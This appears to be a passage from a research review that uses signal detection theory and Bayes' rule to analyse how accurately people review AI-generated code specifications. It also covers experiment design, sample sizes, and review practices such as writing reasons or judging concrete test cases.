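- d′ = −0.025 − (−0.640) = 0.615, or about 0.6
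- c = −½ × (−0.025 − 0.640) = 0.333, or about 0.33

A d′ of zero would mean that people could not tell flawed assertions from good ones. With a d′ of 0.6, a person shown one of each side by side would pick out the flawed one about 67% of the time. The positive c means that participants leaned towards accepting. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have rejected 62% of the flawed assertions and 38% of the good ones. They would still have approved more than a third of the flawed assertions, so low sensitivity is the larger problem.

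The sign of c depends on which answer the researcher treats as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting right advice as the hit and accepting wrong advice as the false alarm. On the same data, that convention gives the same d′ but a c of −0.33.

The table shows how overall accuracy changes when four reviewers differ only in how readily they approve. The first three have a d′ of 0.615.

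| Reviewer | Flawed rejected | Good rejected | Accuracy, half flawed | Accuracy, one in ten flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards accepting (c = 0.33) | 49% | 26% | 61% | 71% |
| No bias (c = 0) | 62% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Leans towards rejecting (c = −0.33) | 74% | 51% | 61% | 51% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

When half of the specifications are flawed, the first three reviewers have nearly the same accuracy, although one of them misses twice as many flaws as another. When one in ten is flawed, the reviewer who accepts every specification without reading it has the highest accuracy.

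*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found such a hidden difference in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the system's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without help. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Knowledge of the task predicted higher sensitivity but had no effect on c. The task was a word puzzle, so the size of the shift may not carry over to code, but a study that compared two review tools by accuracy alone could miss the same effect.

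### Why pooled rates are approximate

The calculation for Kaufman and Murali's experiment uses rates pooled over all participants, and pooling can understate sensitivity. For example, two reviewers could each have a d′ of 1. One is reluctant to reject, and does so for 31% of flawed specifications and 7% of good ones. The other rejects readily, turning down 93% of flawed specifications and 69% of good ones. Their pooled rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of only 0.6.

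Averaging can also hide differences between specifications. Kaufman and Murali published separate rates for five of their 26 functions, and the same formulas give very different results for each function.

| Function | Flawed assertion rejected | Good assertion rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 7.7% | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 81.8% | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 23.1% | −0.20 | 0.83 |
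| `any_int` | 75.0% | 17.6% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| `choose_num` | 60.0% | 38.9% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

People hardly distinguished the good assertion from the flawed one for `common` and `match_parens`. They approved nearly everything for `common`, so they missed the flaw, and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`, so they caught it. For `has_close_elements`, they rejected the good assertion slightly more often than the flawed one. These rates are rough because each is based on few answers, and they aren't typical of the whole set because the first three functions had the largest gaps.

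### The share of flawed items and the pay

The share of flawed specifications can change how people answer, because a reviewer who expects few flaws has reason to approve. Half of the items were flawed in the experiments by Kaufman and Murali and by Siu and colleagues, compared with between 17% and 35% in the Korean studies. Siu and colleagues point out that their participants had no sense of how often the system was right, while real users usually have some expectation.

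An experiment with a lopsided mix of correct and incorrect items needs to report sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) separately. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course that showed participants 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught them to call more images fake. Their d′ rose by 0.36, a significant gain, while c moved by only 0.12 towards "fake", which could be chance, so most of the improvement probably came from telling the two kinds of image apart better.

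Experimenters use many flawed items because a realistic share would require too many judgements. If 3% of specifications were flawed, an experiment would need 5,600 judgements to collect 168 of flawed ones. A compromise is to give one group a set in which half the items are flawed and another group a set in which one in five are, then check whether the groups differ in their threshold for judging an item flawed.

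Payment can also change the threshold. Kaufman and Murali gave each participant a $12 gift card regardless of their score. Siu and colleagues paid each participant $5 plus $0.67 for each right answer, and paid $25 to the best performer. They had no comparison group paid a flat fee, so the effect of the bonuses is unknown.

Paying for right answers is reasonable when half of the items are flawed, but not when few are. The threshold that costs a reviewer least is:

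best c = ln[(share good ÷ share flawed) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false acceptance)] ÷ d′

When half the items are flawed and both kinds of error carry the same penalty, the best criterion c is 0. If one item in ten is flawed and every right answer earns the same, a reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of 0.615 does best with a c of about 3.6, which means approving almost everything. The best c returns to 0 if the penalty for a false acceptance is nine times the penalty for a false rejection. The experimenter should therefore choose the penalties deliberately and tell participants what they are. Siu and colleagues note that mistakes in real validation usually bring punishment, and suggest testing payments framed as losses.

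### Attention and confidence

In a small pilot, Kaufman and Murali found participants began to lose attention after ten items, so they set the limit at ten. Participants in the Korean studies judged between 84 and 127 invariants, and fatigue may have contributed to their mistakes. Randomizing the order keeps fatigue from affecting one kind of specification more than another, and comparing early and late answers shows how much accuracy declines.

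Practice questions with feedback help people understand the task, but they also teach people how often to expect flaws. In Benk and Miller's experiment, two groups who saw recommendations lowered their thresholds between a practice phase with feedback and the test. The practice questions should therefore include the same share of flawed items as the test.

Most of these experiments recorded confidence on a short scale, such as 0 to 5. Researchers can use such a scale to compare people's confidence when right and when wrong, but not to tell whether they were overconfident, because the scale doesn't define how often someone who answers 4 should be right. Asking for the probability that the specification is flawed is better, because if people are well calibrated, about 80% of the specifications they rate at 80% will be flawed.

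Probabilities are also a fairer basis for payment. Participants can be paid by their Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if flawed, 0 if good), where lower is better. An 80% probability that a specification is flawed scores 0.04 if it is flawed and 0.64 if it is good. People get the best score on average by stating what they believe. The experimenter can also check the bell-curve assumption by treating 30%, 50% and 70% as different thresholds and seeing whether all three give about the same d′.

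### Analysing several answers from each person

Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people, because a careful person tends to be right on many questions. Answers about the same specification are also correlated, since a subtle flaw misleads many people. A statistical test that treats every answer as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

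A mixed-effects model accounts for differences between people and between specifications. It estimates the effects of interest, such as the effect of a flaw, along with a separate adjustment for each person and each specification. The adjustment is positive for a person who rejects a lot or a specification that looks odd. The model assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, so a person with few answers has little influence.

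Kaufman and Murali used such a model to predict whether an answer was right. A version that predicts rejection instead gives sensitivity and bias directly:

z(probability of rejecting) = −c + d′ × x + person + specification

Here x is ½ for a flawed specification and −½ for a good one. To compare two review tools, the experimenter adds terms that let c and d′ differ between the groups.

The alternative is to calculate d′ for each person, which works poorly with few items. Someone who rejects all five flawed specifications has a rejection rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items, which changes the rate to 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%. With five items of each kind, a perfect reviewer then gets a d′ of 2.8, so the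 score depends partly on the length of the test.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a new tool raises the share of flawed specifications that people reject from 49% to 64%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting such a rise while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of independent answers, the number of judgements of flawed specifications needed in each group is:

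n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.49 and p₂ = 0.64:

n = 7.84 × (0.2499 + 0.2304) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167

If each person judges five flawed specifications, their answers are not independent, so the experimenter has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them. No published experiment on specifications provides a value for r, so this calculation assumes 0.1. The multiplier is then 1.4, which gives 234 judgements, or about 47 people, per group.

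| Change to the plan | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 74 |
| Ten flawed specifications per person instead of five | 32 |
| Detect a rise to 54% instead of 64% | about 440 |

These figures are minimums because the formula ignores differences between specifications. If every participant judges the same five specifications, the result may not hold for others, however many people take part. Each person should therefore see a random selection from a larger set.

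A rise from 49% to 64% also does not by itself show that the tool helps people tell flawed specifications from good ones. If false rejections also rose from 26% to 40%, d′ would not have changed, and people would only have become more suspicious. If false rejections stayed at 26%, d′ would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. Detecting that rise in d′ with the same 80% chance takes about 365 judgements of flawed specifications and as many of good ones in each group, or roughly 100 people.

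### A protocol for vacuous specifications

A specification that accepts every result cannot capture anyone's intent. The experimenter therefore knows that a vacuous specification is flawed without knowing what the participant wants. The intent still matters for the good specifications, which are needed because otherwise someone who rejected everything would look perfect. A protocol could work like this:

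1. The researchers write ten short requests that leave a decision open, such as "remove the duplicates from a list". For each plausible reading, they write a complete specification and try to break it.
2. Before participants see any code or specification, they describe what they want and give the output for about six inputs that separate the readings. They may mark several outputs as acceptable. The software selects the reading that fits their answers, and drops the request for that person if none does.
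3. The software shows one specification per request, in random order. Five are complete and match the person's reading, three are vacuous, one is weak and one is over-restrictive. The vacuous ones include conditions that never apply, like the one about negative thresholds.
4. For each specification, participants answer the question "Would every program that meets this specification do what you want?" and state the probability that it would not.
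5. Anyone who answers no gives a wrong result that the specification accepts or a right one that it rejects. The software checks the example, which separates people who found the flaw from people who guessed.
6. At the end, participants see a counterexample for each weak or over-restrictive specification they approved, and say whether the difference matters to them. The researchers report the results with and without these corrections, because some people will defend their first answer.

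A random half of the participants can also enter an input and a result and see whether the specification accepts them. With three vacuous specifications per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, about 67 people per group would be enough to detect a 15-point fall in false acceptances from around 50%. Each person receives a fixed payment and a bonus based on the Brier score of a few randomly chosen answers. The researchers should register the main measure in advance, which is the share of vacuous specifications that people approve, reported next to the share of complete ones that they reject. Prasad and colleagues have published software that reproduces their study interfaces and analyses, which could save some work.

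Step 2 may make participants better reviewers than usual, because working out outputs makes them think about unusual cases. To measure this effect, the researchers can ask for the outputs after the judgement on a random half of the requests. On those requests, every participant sees a specification for the most common reading, and the software checks afterwards whether it matched the participant's own reading. If participants approve more vacuous specifications when they haven't yet worked out any outputs, writing a few examples first would be an easy way to improve review.

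## How much a reviewer's approval is worth

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved specification is correct depends on how often reviewers approve correct specifications, how often they approve flawed ones, and what fraction of the proposed specifications are correct.

### From approval rates to a probability

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment approved 73.9% of the good assertions and 51.0% of the flawed ones. Suppose that 80% of a model's assertions are good. Out of 1,000, reviewers would approve 591 of the 800 good ones and 102 of the 200 flawed ones. The probability that an approved assertion is good is then:

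P(good | approved) = (0.8 × 0.739) ÷ (0.8 × 0.739 + 0.2 × 0.510) = 0.85

A reviewer's approval would raise the probability that an assertion is good from 80% to 85%. Reviewers would also reject 307 assertions, of which 209 (68%) would be good, so discarding every rejected assertion would remove about two good ones for each flawed one.

| Good among all proposals | Good among approved | Good among rejected |
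|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 95% | 96% | 91% |

The top row matches the experiment's mix of correct and incorrect proposals. The bottom row is close to the best recent result, in which Faria and colleagues found 106 of 110 model-written Dafny contracts equivalent to expert ones. When proposals are that good, an approval adds almost no evidence that a proposal is correct, and nine in ten rejections are mistakes.

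An approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is good by about 1.45, which is the approval rate for good assertions (0.739) divided by the rate for flawed ones (0.510). If the chance was 80% before the review, or odds of 4 to 1, an approval raises the odds to 5.8 to 1, or about 85%. To raise the chance from 80% to 95%, an approval would have to multiply the odds by 4.75. A reviewer who approves 95% of good specifications would then have to approve no more than 20% of flawed ones.

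These probabilities are estimates. Sampling error alone would put the 85% between about 84% and 87%, and reviewers who expect few flaws would probably approve more readily than people did in an experiment where half the assertions were flawed. A "good" assertion is only one that never rejects a right answer, so it may still be weak.

### Why a second reviewer adds little

If two reviewers were independent, each approval would multiply the odds that an assertion is correct by 1.45. Starting from 80%, or 4 to 1, two approvals would raise the odds to 4 × 1.45 × 1.45 = 8.4 to 1, or 89%. Independence here means that a flawed assertion that fooled the first reviewer is no more likely than other flawed assertions to fool the second. The flawed assertion for `common` breaks this assumption. 90% of the people who saw it approved it, so a second reviewer would probably approve it too.

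Kaufman and Murali's separate rates for five functions show how much this matters. Suppose each proposal is an assertion for one of these functions, chosen at random, and 80% of proposals are good. The table shows the probability that an assertion is good if every reviewer approves it.

| Reviewers, all approving | If they were independent | With each function's own rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
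| 2 | 87% | 85% |
| 3 | 90% | 86% |
| 10 | 98% | 85% |

Approval by ten reviewers is no stronger evidence than approval by two. Nearly all the flawed assertions that all ten reviewers approve are for `common` and `has_close_elements`, where people approve the flawed version about as often as the good one. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the five functions are not typical and chance makes them look more different from each other than they are.

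A much larger experiment found the same pattern in another task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures but presented them as the work of an AI. People caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Only 21% of people recognised that one correct figure was right, because it depended on a distinction between two ways of calculating emissions from electricity. If five people voted on that figure, the majority would be right about 7% of the time, compared with 21% for one person.

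A second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, the filter in *DeCon* runs each postcondition on the examples in the function's description, and it caught 71% of GPT-4's incorrect postconditions. If the examples are right, it never discards a good one. Given 1,000 proposals, 800 of them good, it would keep all 800 and 58 of the flawed ones, so 93% of those left would be good before anyone read them. Two independent reviewers would reach only 89%. A reviewer would add less than usual after the filter, though, because the remaining flaws are ones the examples don't reveal.

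### What each kind of flaw costs

An over-restrictive specification can lead to correct code being made wrong, whereas a weak one leaves the code as it was. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], `common` should return [1], but the flawed assertion accepts only the empty list. A programmer or coding agent that keeps changing the function until the assertion passes will end up with one that drops every shared value that appears more than once in the first list.

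Suppose a model writes 100 functions and 90 are right. If each has a vacuous specification, the 10 wrong functions get through, just as they would with no specification. The vacuous specifications do harm only if the programmer skips other checks because the specifications seem to make them unnecessary. If each function has an over-restrictive specification, up to 90 right functions could become wrong as well.

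But people get a second chance to notice that a specification is over-restrictive, because it raises an error when correct code runs, and someone who investigates may find that the specification is at fault. A weak specification never raises such an error, so nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. The error from an over-restrictive specification may not appear until the program is in use, however. If no test includes a repeated number, the assertion for `has_close_elements` first fails then, and it stops a program that had the right answer.

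The two costs determine whether a review is worth acting on. Suppose that keeping a good specification is worth one unit, keeping a flawed one costs C units, and discarding either is worth nothing. When 80% of proposals are good, the odds that a specification is good are 5.8 to 1 after an approval and 2.1 to 1 after a rejection. This leads to different decisions for different values of C:

- **C below 2.1:** it is best to keep every specification, including those the reviewer rejected.
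- **C between 2.1 and 5.8:** it is best to keep the approved ones and discard the rest.
- **C above 5.8:** it is best to discard even the approved ones, unless a better check is available.

The reviewer's verdict changes the decision only in the middle range. C is usually low for weak specifications because a weak condition still catches some errors, so a reviewer should normally keep it and add to it. C is highest for over-restrictive specifications that an agent enforces without supervision.

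The nearest evidence on approvals of weak assertions comes from Jahangirova and colleagues. Their participants called 45% of flawless assertions free of flaws, but also 33% of weak ones and 26% of over-restrictive ones. If 80% of proposed assertions were flawless and the rest were weak, a reviewer's approval would raise the probability that an assertion is flawless from 80% to about 85%. If the rest were over-restrictive, approval would raise it to about 87%. The study used only nine assertions, so the difference between weak and over-restrictive ones is uncertain.

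### What an approval reveals about the reviewer

Some people approve nearly everything, so their approvals carry little information. If a reviewer approves 95% of good specifications and 90% of flawed ones, an approval raises the probability that a specification is good from 80% to only 81%. An approval would raise it to 88% if the reviewer told good specifications from flawed ones as well as Kaufman and Murali's participants did (the same d′), but leaned towards rejecting as much as those participants leaned towards approving. That reviewer would also reject half of the good specifications.

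Two recent studies suggest that such differences are common. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed industry data and found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. This may be partly because some developers receive better suggestions. Beck and colleagues avoided that problem by giving everyone the same tables. About 1,200 of their participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than the sceptics. The sceptics rejected correct figures more often but were more accurate overall.

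Reviewers' answers also depend on how much effort each one takes. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer false rejections, and their overall accuracy hardly changed (68% compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Reviewing specifications usually has the same imbalance in effort, because approving one takes a click and rejecting one means writing or requesting another.

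Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, made accepting a suggestion as much work as rejecting it. They asked university students to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four with deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with made-up references. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to write a short reason for each decision.

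Students who had to write reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who didn't. The reduction was significant for all four types of flawed suggestion. Students who wrote reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding". Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without.

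This experiment was about writing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code. The result is consistent with Kaufman and Murali's follow-up, in which ten programmers who had to explain their reasoning aloud approved about 75% of the good assertions and 20% of the flawed ones. An approval from that group would raise the probability that an assertion is good from 80% to 94%, although ten people are too few for a reliable estimate.

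The table applies the same calculation to other tasks, assuming each time that 80% of the items are good. The figures for tests come from the screened crowd workers whom Pastore and colleagues recruited.

| What people judged | Good ones approved | Flawed ones approved | Good among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing suggestions, with a click | 81% | 65% | 83% |
| Assertions written by a model | 74% | 51% | 85% |
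| Writing suggestions, with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 89% |
| Expected outputs of tests, unclear documentation | 62% | 22% | 92% |
| Expected outputs of tests, clear documentation | 92% | 13% | 97% |

Approval of an expected output is worth the most, but it covers only one input. The people and materials differed between rows, so the table can't show how much of the difference in worth comes from the kind of item reviewed.

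### Whether to ask for confirmation at all

Researchers disagree about what follows from these numbers. Lahiri, who proposes specifications as the main interface between people and generated code, argues that even a little confirmation is useful. A user can start with a few tests at the points where different programs behave differently, and write fuller specifications only where reliability matters more. He cites a study by Fakhoury and colleagues in which people who judged tests picked the right program about twice as often. The approved tests also remain useful for checking later versions. For larger programs, he points to conditions that hold for a whole class, since one well-chosen condition can replace hundreds about single functions.

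Confirming an assertion is also quick, taking Kaufman and Murali's participants about 105 seconds. If 80% of proposals are good and a reviewer asks for a new one after each rejection, an approved assertion takes about two and a half minutes. Among 100 approved assertions, about 15 would be flawed, compared with 20 without review, so avoiding each flaw takes roughly 50 minutes of review. That is worthwhile for a payment system but not for a throwaway script.

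The opposing view is that confirmation does harm when people trust it too much. Kaufman and Murali's participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and Prasad and colleagues warn that asking people to judge complex formulas leads to "meaningless confirmation". If a programmer then skips a test that would have caught more flaws than the review did, the review has made the program less reliable. A proof can make this worse, because the program may look certain to be correct although its specification has only an 85% chance of being good.

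*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Access to AI advice that was mostly wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, and they were more confident. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests that people could still judge for themselves when they had a reason to. Similarly, a programmer who hasn't decided how a function should treat repeated numbers may accept a plausible assertion about them without noticing that the question was open.

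These experiments give a strong reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as a final check. They give a weaker reason not to ask for it, because the approvals carried some information. A tool could report an approval as modest evidence instead of marking the specification as verified.

Prasad and colleagues propose instead that people judge concrete cases and a tool find the cases worth judging. In their experiment, this more than doubled the share of people who noticed that all the candidate regular expressions were wrong. Experienced users also seemed to want the cases. Of the 14 participants with advanced experience of regular expressions who had judged strings without seeing the expressions, only 2 said they would have confidently chosen an expression for every problem without testing it.

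The function `common` shows why this could work for assertions too. In Lahiri's example, a user is asked whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2], and says no. If the user also confirms that the right result is [2], a tool can run the flawed assertion on that case, and the assertion fails. The user has then exposed an error that 90% of readers missed, and did not have to read the assertion to do it.

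Judging cases doesn't establish that a specification is strong, since a vacuous one accepts every right output the user confirms. A tool therefore has to check strength separately, for example by testing whether the specification rejects wrong outputs. But a strict automatic check would often leave the user without any specification. The method in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* accepted a specification for only 30% of tasks in one evaluation and 9% in another, compared with 73% and 49% for choosing the most common of several candidates.

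The evidence for these practices varies widely:

| Practice | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Judge cases that separate several candidates | 50 people per group did better than readers of formulas in all 14 comparisons, 8 of them significant |
| Judge tests before choosing a program | 15 programmers chose correctly more often |
| Repair an assertion using a test that exposes its flaw | 15 of 15 people succeeded with an over-restrictive assertion, compared with 6 of 14 without the tool |
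| Write a reason for every decision | 129 students accepted fewer flawed suggestions, but for writing and not code |
| Read an explanatory comment | 86 programmers did not become significantly more accurate |
| Judge one case that separates two candidate assertions | none, because a program played the user |
| Review an English specification instead of the code | none yet |

The sixth practice comes from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. In one of its examples, the two candidates differ only when a null element is inserted into a collection, so the user has to decide whether to allow that. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) presents a related technique for the specification language Alloy, with a prototype that generates tests to help a user choose among several specifications. Both techniques rest on the reasonable assumption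 that people judge a well-chosen case more accurately than a formula. Results for regular expressions and access-control policies support this assumption, but nobody seems to have tested it for assertions in ordinary code, or together with an automatic check of strength.
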